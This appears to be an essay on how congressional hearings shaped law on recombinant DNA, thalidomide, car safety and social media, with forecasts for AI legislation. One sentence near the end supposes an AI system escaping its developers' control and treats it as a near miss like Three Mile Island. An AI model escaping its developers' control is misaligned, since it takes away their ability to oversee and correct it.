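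They disagreed about who would have the power to apply it. Kennedy's Senate bill began as the administration's proposal, under which HEW would license laboratories. In July his committee reported a version that gave this power to a new national commission of eleven members, six of whom had to be non-biologists. Scientific societies lobbied hard against it, objecting to the extra bureaucracy and to so much lay control. Fornell (1977), a university patent officer, wrote in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* that the name "National Recombinant DNA Safety Regulation Commission" was "a tip off of things to come". The Senate never voted on the bill.

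Zimmerman blamed the stalemate on scientists who misunderstood administrative law and on members who loaded the bills with minor amendments. He had helped draft the legislation, so he had reason to blame others. But his account of the next attempt suggests that the disagreement was real. Rogers's side offered a simple two-year measure, endorsed by Fredrickson, with inspections, civil fines of $5,000 and the existing containment rules. Zimmerman expected the main fight to be over preemption, or how far the federal law would override stricter state and local rules. Universities wanted strong preemption, since Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already shown that a town could regulate the laboratories within its borders. Environmental groups wanted towns to keep that power. This bill also failed.

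When the scientists defined the hazard of recombinant DNA, they set aside the question of who decides. That question then became the main obstacle to a law on the hazard.

Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois opened another set of hearings before a Senate science subcommittee in November 1977. *Regulation of recombinant DNA research* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 1978) covers three days of them. By then, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had breached the guidelines by cloning an insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They repeated the work with an approved plasmid and did not mention the lapse when they announced their success in May. William Rutter, a director of the laboratory, felt that the subcommittee had treated him badly. The breach showed that an honor system could fail even among scientists who risked losing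 their grants. The subcommittee followed up with an oversight report, *Recombinant DNA research and its applications* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 1978), but Congress passed no statute.

Each year of delay without an accident also made a new regulator harder to justify. Singer had already told Thornton that none of the experiments so far had shown any sign of producing a hazardous organism. The guidelines also already covered part of the work a new regulator would have done.

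Human heredity became a subject of study. Zimmerman's two-year bill would have set up a commission on the long-term uses of gene splicing, and he stressed that it would have no regulatory role. After the bill died, *Splicing Life* (1982), a report by the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, examined the social and ethical issues of genetic engineering with human beings.

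### Was the narrow question the right one?

On one reading, the scientists reduced a large public question to a small technical one that they were qualified to answer. Singer's testimony supports this, because she said openly that they had posed the problem as one of safety. This made biologists the natural witnesses, since a bishop or a union official has little to add on whether a weakened *E. coli* can survive in the human gut. But biologists have no special authority on who should own the technique, and one whose university is applying for a patent has an interest in the answer.

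The other reading is that the scientists chose well. Nobody has confirmed an epidemic caused by an escaped gene-spliced bacterium. The rules were strict at first, but they concerned something testable, so NIH could revise them as evidence came in. Singer accepted that the precautions had slowed her colleagues but thought the delay useful because it left time to learn. Laypeople in Cambridge had reached a similar view. The city had appointed a citizens' review board, whose work Singer praised, and the city council had endorsed the guidelines.

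The good safety record only partly supports the second reading. It is equally consistent with containment having worked and with there having been little to contain. It also doesn't show whether Congress should have dealt with patents or human heredity at the same time. Singer argued that society can judge uses only after the knowledge exists. That is a good argument about cloning people, which nobody could do in 1977, but a much weaker one about ownership, because the patent applications were already on file.

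A narrow definition did have a practical advantage, because NIH could turn "keep the organism in the laboratory" into a table of experiments and precautions within about a year and a half of Asilomar. It is hard to imagine any agency doing that with "let those at risk share in the choice". A broader inquiry might have left the country with no rules in 1976. The narrowing was therefore probably a sound way to handle the danger of escape, but it gave the people with the most at stake in the research too much say over what Congress should think about.

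### Who testifies, and when

One case cannot show whether committees usually hear new subjects this way. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You sorted 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018 by employer. A quarter were executive branch officials. About 8 percent came from universities and think tanks, 9 percent from corporations and 6 percent from trade associations. Fewer than 3 percent were citizens who spoke for no organization.

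The three researchers then measured how much analysis each type of witness supplied. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they calculated the share of each witness's words that came from a list associated with analytical reasoning. Officials and researchers scored highest, and unaffiliated citizens and religious groups scored lowest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official used about 32 more of the listed words than a citizen did. Because the score measures vocabulary, a father who describes exactly how a car killed his son may score low and still tell a committee something that no official knows.

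The witnesses also change once a chair has a bill. Ban and colleagues found that committees without a bill drew a larger share of their witnesses from officials, researchers and corporations. Committees with a bill called more witnesses of more kinds, and a larger share came from labor unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues think a chair who is still exploring a subject wants expertise, while a chair with a bill to pass wants to know whom it will affect and who will oppose it. Thornton's hearings fit the exploratory pattern well. If the pattern holds generally, specialists define the hazard first, and the people who will live with the remedy testify after that definition is settled.

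Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, tested the same idea in a different way. He looked at witnesses from leading research universities at hearings between 1969 and 2021 and compared the official summary of each hearing with those of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. A hearing counted as novel if its summary used words that the earlier ones had not, or if its meaning, measured with a language model, was far from theirs. Academics took a larger share of the seats at novel hearings. At House science committee hearings, their predicted share was about six percentage points higher for a fairly unfamiliar subject than for a fairly familiar one. The increase would probably be smaller in committees that invite fewer academics. Think tanks and federal agencies, by contrast, gained seats as a subject became familiar.

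Dye's explanation is that universities reward scholars for original work whether or not politicians want it, so academics know about a problem before anyone else has a reason to study it. Think tanks and agencies have to show that somebody uses their work, so they wait until a subject has an audience. Dye seems right about who has the knowledge, but academics can be independent of politicians and still have a stake in the outcome. The biologists of 1977 understood the hazard early because it came from their own experiments, and the rules under discussion would govern their laboratories.

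A committee can correct for this by calling more people, but committees now call far fewer. The number of House witnesses peaked at 29,665 in the Congress of 1977 to 1979, which considered most of the recombinant DNA bills. By the end of the period Ban and colleagues studied, Congress was hearing from about a fifth as many witnesses as at the peak, though their data were missing some recent hearings. They suggest possible causes including the 1995 cuts in the number of subcommittees and the shift of power from chairs to party leaders.

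Individual hearings also have fewer witnesses than they once did. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, in *Field Hearings and Congressional Oversight*, studied 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that the average number of witnesses fell by about half a witness with every two-year Congress, or nine or ten over the period. The number fell most at hearings outside Washington, where local people can most easily testify. The committees in the study heard almost 5,500 witnesses at such hearings in the Congress of 1977 to 1979 and 580 in that of 2009 to 2010.

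The range of opinion has also narrowed, but only on some subjects. *Congressional dysfunction* (2016), by the same three authors, reported that members were getting more one-sided information than before. Their later paper, *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (2020), broke the trend down by subject and found a significant move toward one-sided hearings on only five of 19 issues, including health and trade. Science and technology hearings became more likely to include differing views or neutral analysis, though a single dissenting witness was enough for a hearing to count as balanced. The number of witnesses at these hearings held steady at a fairly low average of eight. Science hearings also had the steepest fall of any subject in attention to solutions, as the share that examined a proposed bill or regulation dropped by about four percentage points with each Congress.

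### What to expect of AI testimony

If AI follows recombinant DNA, lawmakers will first ask the people who build it what is dangerous about it. Those people will tend to name dangers they know how to study and propose remedies they could carry out themselves, such as testing a model before release. This will probably help catastrophic risks get lawmakers' attention. In 1975 the warning of an epidemic came from insiders who had a plan for preventing one, and Congress took it more seriously than the Joint Committee had taken the forecast of a reactor disaster. Questions about who owns the technology and who may decide to stop it will probably come up too, and lead to requests for a study.

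Dye's results imply that academics will make up their largest share of witnesses in the early hearings, while the subject is new. The findings of Ban and colleagues imply that unions, trade associations and membership groups will appear in large numbers once committees have bills to consider. These groups mostly represent people concerned about jobs, prices and markets, so familiar economic harms should take up more of the testimony as legislation gets closer, even if nobody has refuted the warnings of catastrophe. The witness lists of the AI hearings since 2023 can test part of this prediction.

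A law could still fail over who has the power to regulate, even if every party agreed on the safety standard. Preemption divided universities from environmental groups in 1978, and it could divide AI companies from state governments in the same way. Voluntary rules might again persuade Congress that it can wait, but they would be weaker this time. NIH could enforce its guidelines in university laboratories because it paid for the work, while private investors pay for most of the development of the most capable AI models. Companies were a gap in the system of control in 1977, but they make up most of what AI rules would need to cover.

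## How a disaster changes what a bill is about: drug prices and thalidomide

Congress let its recombinant DNA bills die during years when nothing went wrong in the laboratories. In 1962 a prescription drug bill was also close to dying when news of the thalidomide disaster broke, and it became law within three months. Its sponsor had wanted to lower drug prices, but the law did almost nothing about prices and instead required companies to prove that their drugs work.

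### The case against the drug companies

Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly. He recounts in *The Fruits of Price Investigation* that the subcommittee began hearings in July 1957 on "administered prices", meaning prices that a few dominant sellers set and hold steady. The hearings started with steel and reached prescription drugs in December 1959.

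Kefauver's staff opened with a bottle of 100 tablets of prednisolone, an arthritis drug. According to Time's *The Double Image*, the Schering Corporation charged druggists $17.90 for it, though it spent $1.57 to buy the drug from another maker and bottle it. Schering's president, Francis Brown, answered that this left out research, administration, taxes and selling, which brought the cost to $12.30. Even on his figures, Schering kept $5.60, or 31 percent of the price. The staff then presented hormone tablets that Schering bought in France for 12 cents per 60 and sold wholesale for $8.40.

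Upjohn, Merck and Pfizer charged the same price as Schering. Upjohn's president said that if his company had charged less, Schering would have matched its price and nobody would have gained. A small company, Premo, sold the government 1,000 tablets of the closely related prednisone for $20.01, while Merck charged druggists $179. Mike Gorman complained that some patients could not afford new tranquilizers, according to a National Library of Medicine summary of his testimony.

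The executives said that high prices paid for research. Merck's president, John Connor, testified that his company had learned to mass-produce cortisone only after a 15-year search for a treatment for a rare disease, and had then cut the price from $200 to $20 a gram before it had a competitor. The argument was a serious one, since a few successful drugs have to pay for many failures, but it was weaker for Upjohn, which spent 28.6 percent of its budget on salesmen and other promotion and 9 percent on research.

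Drug companies earned 21.4 percent a year on their net worth, against 11 percent for American industry as a whole. In its 1961 report, *Administered Prices*, the subcommittee also looked at 11 companies that sold both drugs and other goods, and all of them made higher profits on their drug sales. The same managers ran both sides of each business, so the subcommittee reasoned that good management could not be the whole explanation and that control of the market must be part of it. The comparison does not rule out that a difference in risk also played a part.

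Kefauver put much of the blame for high drug prices on patents. Wilkening (2019) explains in *The price of pills* that American law let a company patent a molecule itself, while many countries allowed patents only on the process for making it. By Kefauver's figures, drugs cost 1.8 to 3 times as much in the United States as elsewhere. A company could also alter a molecule slightly, patent the result and advertise it as an advance.

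Drugmakers advertised to doctors, because doctors chose the drugs and patients paid for them. By 1959, 44 states required pharmacists to dispense the exact brand prescribed, up from four in 1953. Drugmakers spent about $750 million on advertising in 1959. Some advertisements ran at the same time as studies that disproved their claims. Louis Lasagna, a pharmacologist at Johns Hopkins, told the senators that companies were selling stronger doses of old drugs as new medicines. KFF Health News' *Talk About Déjà Vu* quotes him comparing this to saying "that a dime is more potent than two nickels".

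The demand for proof of efficacy, evidence that a drug does what its maker claims, grew partly out of this complaint. A doctor who cannot tell which new drugs work has little reason to prescribe a cheap old one. Requiring proof of efficacy could therefore help lower prices as well as reduce bad medicine.

### A clause with two sponsors

Since 1938 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had checked new drugs for safety but not for efficacy. Winton Rankin, a senior FDA official at the time of the hearings, recalled in a National Library of Medicine interview (*Winton Rankin*, 1974) that his colleagues first wondered what an inquiry into prices had to do with them. Kefauver's subcommittee did not normally handle drug law, so they assumed his bill would fail. The hearings then embarrassed the agency by revealing how much its antibiotics chief, Henry Welch, earned from outside work for medical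 magazines. Rankin conceded that the hearings "woke up" the FDA, whose staff had known that companies lied to doctors but had thought doctors too smart to be fooled.

Before introducing a bill, Kefauver visited the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, and asked what powers he wanted. Theodore Ellenbogen drafted legislation for HEW, the FDA's parent department. In the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), he insisted that HEW had been planning an efficacy rule before Kefauver got involved. He said officials had raised the idea at Kefauver's hearings without the clearance they needed, and Kefauver had taken it up. Ellenbogen had an interest in crediting his department, but his account fits Rankin's memory of the visit.

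By 1961 the efficacy clause had the support of a senator worried about overpriced drugs and a department that wanted the power for its own reasons. The patent clauses had much less support inside the government. At the FDA, Rankin said, "we considered it foreign to anything that was of interest to us".

### How the bill lost its patent clauses

Kefauver introduced his bill, S. 1552, in April 1961, after 17 months of hearings and more than 10,000 pages of testimony. Its main measure against high prices was compulsory licensing. After three years, the owner of a drug patent would have to let other companies make the drug in return for a royalty, which Wilkening puts at 8 percent.

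William Graham, chairman of the drugmakers' association, said the bill threatened the industry's existence, and companies ran magazine advertisements contrasting American medicine with Soviet medicine. The American Medical Association attacked the efficacy clause, arguing that only doctors using a drug widely could judge whether it worked. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* liked most of the bill's principles but asked why drugs should have different patent rules from other products. Kefauver refused to give up any provision, and the Kennedy administration stopped supporting him.

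The Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly's *Drug Industry Antitrust Act* (1962) records five days of hearings early that year on the advertising clauses alone. But Kefauver did not control the full Judiciary Committee, which removed the patent clauses. In June, HEW officials and the staff of senior committee members met without him to weaken the rest of the bill, and he protested on the Senate floor.

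### Thalidomide

On July 15, 1962, Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors abroad had prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness, and thousands of children had been born with missing or shortened arms and legs.

The William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Kelsey found the company's safety evidence more anecdotal than clinical, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, so she had to keep telling Merrell its application was incomplete. Early in 1961 she read a British report linking the drug to nerve damage and asked for more data, including proof that it was safe in pregnancy.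 Merrell pressed her hard for approval. Late that year a German doctor connected the drug with the birth defects, and in March 1962 Merrell withdrew its application.

Review under the existing law had worked, but thalidomide had still reached American patients as an experimental drug. *Orphans in the Market* explains that a company could send an unapproved drug to any qualified investigator as long as the label called it experimental. Merrell had given thalidomide to about 1,200 physicians without the FDA's knowledge, and some of them were treating pregnant women. The FDA links 17 American births of deformed infants to the drug. The agency asked the Justice Department to prosecute Merrell, but the department declined, partly because it thought the rules on experimental drugs were too vague.

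Congress then moved quickly. The House commerce committee, which had held four days of hearings in June, held four more in August (U.S. Congress, *Drug Industry Act of 1962*, 1962). On August 21 the Senate Judiciary Committee proposed further amendments to the bill it had weakened (*Drug Industry act of 1962*, 1962). The Senate passed the bill unanimously that month, but senators still voted down Kefauver's attempt to restore a measure to lower prices, according to a newspaper report, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*. President Kennedy signed the law on October 10.

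The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) kept the number of Kefauver's bill. The law's official title covers the safety, effectiveness and reliability of drugs, their names, and factory inspection, but does not mention price.

| Subject | Kefauver's bill, April 1961 | Law of October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of patented drugs | Compulsory after three years, for a royalty | Dropped |
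| Patents on modified drugs | Only if the new version had a significantly greater effect | Dropped |
| Efficacy | Proof before sale | Proof before sale, from well-controlled studies, plus a review of drugs cleared since 1938 |
| Drug factories | Federal license for every manufacturer | No license, but manufacturing standards and regular inspections |
| Generic names | HEW to choose them; same size as the brand name on labels | HEW may choose them; at least half the size |
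| Advertising | FDA to check claims | FDA to control prescription drug advertising, which must disclose side effects |
| Experimental drugs | Not the focus of the bill | FDA may require animal tests first; patients must give informed consent |

The law also ended approval by default. The FDA now had 180 days to decide on a new drug, and a company could not sell it without the agency's approval.

### Why proof of efficacy survived

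The rules on experimental drugs directly addressed the disaster. But thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the efficacy clause, which required proof that a drug worked, would not have protected any children. Rankin told the National Library of Medicine's interviewer that the episode "didn't have to do with efficacy at all", but that it had clearly got the efficacy clause into the law.

Kelsey's reason for refusing the drug may help explain this. She had objected to anecdotes offered in place of proper studies, so a rule requiring companies to run proper studies sounded like support for her. The same reviewer could also check efficacy in the same application. Regulating prices would have required different evidence and different staff, at an agency that had believed for 50 years that prices were outside its responsibility. Some FDA physicians had doubted that a government agency could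 judge efficacy, but their superiors had overruled them, and the agency supported the clause by the time Congress was ready to act.

Opposition to drug testing had also weakened more than opposition to compulsory licensing. After July, a senator who voted against testing would have had to explain himself to frightened parents. A vote against compulsory licensing carried no such risk, and the industry's argument that patents paid for new medicines was as strong as it had been in June.

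Requiring proof of efficacy also failed to lower prices as Kefauver had hoped. It did drive most fixed combinations of antibiotics off the market. But the required trials lengthened the time needed to develop a drug, and in 1984 Congress gave companies extra patent protection for new drugs in the approval process. Wilkening concludes that Kefauver's law led indirectly to longer patents, the opposite of what he had wanted.

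### Did the disaster write the law?

In *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, Margaret Hamburg, a later FDA commissioner, describes the 1962 law as Congress's response to the birth defects caused by thalidomide. A recent and more hostile account, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, calls it a prime example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". The historian who interviewed Rankin and Ellenbogen thought there would probably have been no law without thalidomide.

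In *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* (2012), the historians of medicine Jeremy Greene and Scott Podolsky accept that the scandal drove the bill through. But they argue that people have forgotten the price hearings that shaped it and the measures Congress cut, and that the problems behind those measures have never gone away. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, similarly warns that, in drug regulation generally, attention to one notorious drug can hide an institutional history that began long before it.

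Panic is a poor explanation for the efficacy clause, which Kefauver's subcommittee and HEW had both been discussing well before July 1962. It better explains the rules on experimental drugs, which Congress wrote in a few weeks. Greene and Podolsky are more convincing about the content of the rest of the law, though some of it came from HEW and reached Kefauver through the hearings. The disaster explains when the law passed. Rankin thought that without Kefauver the FDA might have got a weaker law toward the end of the 1960s, which suggests that thalidomide alone would not have produced the law of 1962.

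### Oil spills, earthquakes and Three Mile Island

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, compared the effects of oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), using news coverage and testimony to Congress. He calls such a disaster a focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. The simultaneous discovery matters because officials and companies can't prepare their own version of the story before the public hears of it. Thalidomide meets this definition only in part. The news was sudden, but the injuries had accumulated abroad for years, and the FDA knew about them before most Americans did.

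Birkland found that large events drew attention, but the effect of that attention depended on who was already organized around the subject. Seismologists and engineers had research and proposals ready, and after earthquakes they used hearings to argue for safer buildings and more study. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and the hearings after them dealt largely with relief for the places they hit. Oil spills set environmental groups against the oil industry. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a law about liability for spills, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

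His main nuclear case is Three Mile Island. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at a reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment held and little radiation escaped, so the industry could say the safety systems had worked, while its opponents could say the country had been lucky. More than 100,000 people left the area as officials gave confusing advice.

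President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which found that regulators had concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks and neglected small failures and operators' mistakes. Congress put some of the lessons into the 1980 act that authorized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. The act raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000 and tied new operating licenses to emergency plans for the surrounding area. The House had already rejected a moratorium on permits to build new plants.

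The nuclear moratorium failed much as compulsory licensing had. In both cases Congress gave an existing regulator more powers of a kind the regulator was willing to use, and refused the measure that would have cost the industry most. The nuclear law was more modest than the drug law, perhaps because nobody could point to injured children, as they could with thalidomide.

### If an AI disaster happened

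A disaster involving AI would probably get some law passed quickly, but Congress would be likely to fill it with measures that somebody had already drafted, even if they didn't closely match the disaster. If a chatbot had injured children, for example, a bill could combine child-safety rules with a requirement to test frontier AI for catastrophic risks, provided that its sponsors had already written one and the same regulator could enforce both. The testing requirement would also need an agency that wanted to enforce it, as the efficacy clause had in 1962. Congress has not yet made any agency responsible for approving AI models before release, so supporters would have to create the regulator as well as the rule while attention lasted.

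After an AI disaster, lawmakers would be most likely to drop a bill's measures against familiar economic harms, even if hearings on those harms had led to the bill. A lawmaker could support safety tests and still vote against limits on market power, as senators did with drug patents. A fraud or market crash caused by AI would be different, because the disaster itself would be economic.

The effect of a near miss would depend on whether it visibly hurt anyone. The United States largely avoided the thalidomide disaster, but people could see photographs of children the drug had harmed elsewhere. If an AI system escaped its developers' control for a time and hurt nobody, Three Mile Island would be the closer precedent. Lawmakers would probably settle for emergency plans, incident reports and larger fines, and let companies build the next system.

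## How victims, insiders and company documents move lawmakers: car safety and social media

The thalidomide story shocked the public within days, but road deaths, which came a few at a time every day, never had that effect. Even after they passed 40,000 a year in 1962, Congress left car safety almost entirely to the states until 1966. The change followed a Senate investigation in which the most damaging evidence concerned General Motors' treatment of a critic. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, brought senators the company's own research on several kinds of harm, and the senators concentrated on one of them.

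### From the driver to the car

The death toll had been public for decades. *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, by the highway historian Weingroff, quotes President Truman telling a 1947 conference that the previous year's 33,500 traffic deaths would have shocked the whole world if they had happened at once in one community. Truman mostly blamed drivers and the states that licensed them. He complained that in his home state of Missouri, anyone could buy a license at the corner drugstore for 25 cents.

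Carmakers also blamed drivers, as did the National Safety Council, a private body that urged people to drive carefully and compiled the country's accident statistics. In 1961 the president of General Motors, John Gordon, dismissed the "amateur engineers" who thought cars could be made crashproof.

Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator and former governor of Connecticut, opened hearings on traffic safety on March 22, 1965. His subcommittee dealt with the organization of the executive branch and had no bill on cars before it, so he asked how well the 16 federal agencies involved in traffic safety were doing. The hearings extended into another committee's jurisdiction. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), the subcommittee held 11 hearings over the following year and questioned 46 witnesses.

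Ribicoff began by noting that about 48,000 people had died on the roads in 1964, some 10 percent more than the year before, and warned that the toll would reach 100,000 a year by 1975 if the death rate kept rising. Witnesses then disagreed about how to calculate that rate. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024) sets out both sides. The safety council divided deaths by miles driven, and on that measure the rate had fallen from 11.4 per 100 million miles in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962 before it began to rise again. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who advised the subcommittee without pay, preferred to divide by population, which gave 26.1 deaths per 100,000 people in 1940 and 24.9 in 1964. Both calculations were correct, but the council's suggested that its safety campaigns were working, while Nader's suggested that Americans were about as likely to die on the road in a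 given year as they had been in 1940.

Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the design of American cars, in November 1965. Testifying the following February, he argued that cars should protect people when drivers make mistakes, with steering columns that collapse, fuel tanks that don't rupture and safer instrument panels. "A civilized society should want to protect even the nut behind the wheel," he said. He also cited a government finding that the drivers who have accidents one year are almost entirely different from those who have them the next, so taking repeat offenders off the road would barely reduce the next year's toll.

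The safety council replied that industry money paid for only about 14 percent of its traffic programs and that it had recommended safer vehicle design since 1924. It also made the fair point that Nader had neglected seat belt use, without which much of the new equipment would do less good.

Nader's main argument was not new. He and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who testified before Ribicoff as an assistant secretary of labor, had each made it in a magazine article in 1959. Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman, had held House hearings on car design in the 1950s. Years of effort got him a few narrow laws on brake fluid, seat belts and, in 1964, the safety of cars the federal government bought. Something besides the argument must have changed by 1966.

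### General Motors and its detectives

In early March 1966 the press reported that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. The detectives had asked his acquaintances about his personal life and, because his parents came from Lebanon, whether he was antisemitic. The company first called this a routine check on whether he was working for people suing over its Chevrolet Corvair. Ribicoff suspected the company of trying to intimidate a witness and summoned its president, James Roche.

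Roche testified on March 22 before a packed room and a national television audience. He said he had not known about the investigation while it was under way, took responsibility for it and apologized to Nader and the subcommittee. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* describes him as an embarrassed witness from the world's most profitable corporation. Ribicoff told Nader that the detectives had cost $6,700 and had not found a thing on him.

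The investigation gave the hearings a victim people could name and made the carmakers' assurances about safety harder to believe, though it had no bearing on whether the Corvair was dangerous. Nader's book became a bestseller. He later told the Academy of Achievement that the detectives had outraged some members of Congress and "helped the legislation".

The car safety hearings probably made the law stricter, though they did not start it. President Johnson had promised a bill in January and sent one to Congress on March 2. The bill allowed the government to set safety standards but did not require it to. According to Time's *Toward Safer Cars*, Ribicoff objected that the administration should have to set standards, and that under its plan they could not apply before the 1970 models. The trade paper *Automotive News* reported that carmakers first wanted no bill, then a discretionary one, and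 asked the House for mandatory standards after the headlines about detectives. Its reporter thought House members had strengthened the bill partly to avoid looking as if they had sold out.

### What the 1966 act required and left out

The Senate passed the bill 76–0 in June. The University of Delaware Library records a House vote of 371–0 in August, and Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9. The act ordered the secretary of commerce to issue the first standards by January 31, 1967, and revised ones a year later. Manufacturers could not sell new cars that failed the standards. The act also required them to tell owners about safety defects and allowed federal inspectors to enter their plants. The tight first deadline was realistic because the secretary could copy the standards written for government cars under Roberts's law.

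The policy still addressed drivers. A second act, signed the same day, required every state to run a highway safety program, including licensing and driver education.

The Senate Commerce Committee removed criminal penalties for individual car executives at the industry's request, according to a June 1966 press report (Papers Past, *Safer-Car Legislation In U.S*). The act has only civil penalties, of up to $1,000 for each violation and $400,000 for a related series, which was little money to General Motors. The Senate later rejected criminal penalties for executives who knowingly hide defects, the year after General Motors admitted responding too slowly to a faulty ignition switch (Claims Journal, 2015).

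The act also let manufacturers tell owners about a defect without repairing it for free. According to an encyclopedia article, *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, Congress considered requiring free repairs in 1969 but dropped the idea when carmakers promised to provide them anyway. After carmakers broke that promise in 1971 and 1972, Congress required free repairs by law. Nader had testified that yearly restyling added more than $700 to the price of a car, but the safety act did not address this familiar economic harm.

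Traffic deaths kept rising after 1966, to a peak of 54,589 in 1972, because Americans drove more each year, but deaths per mile fell. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credits the 1966 laws with saving more than 3.5 million lives by 2014. That estimate is probably too high, since the death rate per mile had already halved between 1940 and 1962.

### What Haugen told the Senate

Haugen testified on October 5, 2021, before a Senate consumer protection subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. She had copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal research and given them to Congress, securities regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. Much of her testimony concerned engagement-based ranking, in which software favors the posts most likely to draw clicks, comments and shares. Posts that provoke strong reactions do well under this system. The harms she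 described, as recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), extended well beyond those to children.

| Harm | What Haugen said |
|---|---|
| Children and teenagers | Instagram, which Facebook owns, could lead girls from healthy recipes to posts promoting anorexia. Bullying followed children home, and 5 to 6 percent of 14-year-olds admitted they could not control their use. |
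| Ethnic violence | Ranking fanned violence in Ethiopia, where Facebook's safety systems covered two of six languages. She also cited Myanmar. |
| Elections and political division | Facebook loosened its safeguards after the 2020 election and had to restore them on January 6, 2021. |
| Deception | Sales staff assured advertisers that Facebook removed the hate speech it found, but it caught only 3 to 5 percent. |

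Haugen also raised national security, telling the senators that her counterespionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. In December she repeated the concern to a House subcommittee. According to the *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), Facebook's products "weaken our national security".

Most of the senators asked mainly about children. Jerry Moran of Kansas tried to widen the discussion by asking for examples beyond teenage girls, and Haugen answered with the bullying of schoolchildren. When he asked again for examples "besides youth", she described the violence in Ethiopia and politicians who took positions their own voters disliked because those positions got more distribution on Facebook. Moran then moved on to revenue. Maria Cantwell of Washington pressed her on Myanmar and Ethiopia, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota pressed her on January 6.

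Neither Haugen's expertise nor the strength of the documents explains the focus on teenagers. She had worked on political misinformation and counterespionage, and she told Edward Markey of Massachusetts that she "did not work directly on anything involving teen mental health". She also testified that in April 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had rejected a change that would slow the spread of dangerous posts, even in countries at risk of violence, if it reduced the company's measure of engagement. That is at least as clear a record of a known danger as anything in the research on teenagers.

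Politics better explains why lawmakers focused on harm to children. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about what was wrong with political content. Ted Cruz of Texas named harm to children and "political censorship" as two of the biggest concerns about Facebook, while Democrats worried that the company removed too little. Both parties could agree about anorexia. The victims were also constituents, unlike people in Ethiopia. Blumenthal said parents had been contacting him about eating disorders, self-injury and suicide.

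### Five years of bills

Markey told Haugen, "We will act," but Congress's term ended without it passing any of the bills on privacy, ranking software and platforms' legal immunity that senators had promoted at the hearing.

The bill that lasted was the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, introduced in February 2022. Its central clause is a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against specified harms to minors. Like the 1966 car act, it makes companies responsible for the design of their products. Haugen had also blamed design when she told senators that the problem was not simply that some users were "angry or unstable".

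The Senate passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package 267–117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the duty of care, which senators call essential. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's bill, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) carried a photograph of a Los Angeles memorial where large model smartphones displayed pictures of 50 children who had died because of online harm.

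In 2024, Congress did act on one national security worry about social media, passing a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The law covered foreign ownership, while Haugen had complained about an American company's weak defenses against foreign spies.

Congress took a year and a half to go from its first hearing on car safety to a statute, and it has taken more than three times as long on social media. In 1966 the government had a list of safety features it could require at once. Haugen said that no regulator had "a menu of solutions" for Facebook, because the company kept its workings hidden. Another obstacle is that rules about which posts a teenager sees raise First Amendment questions, while rules about steering columns do not.

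### Comic books, television and video games

That constitutional limit helps explain an older pattern, in which lawmakers hold hearings on what children read or watch, threaten a law, and accept a promise from the industry.

In the spring of 1954 a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency examined crime and horror comics. Estes Kefauver, who would hold hearings on drug prices five years later, was a member. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham testified that comics helped cause delinquency. William Gaines, who published some of the goriest comics, said a cover showing a severed head was in good taste for a horror comic. Congress passed no law, but by that autumn most publishers had adopted a code that banned much of what the senators had complained about, and Gaines was giving up his horror titles.

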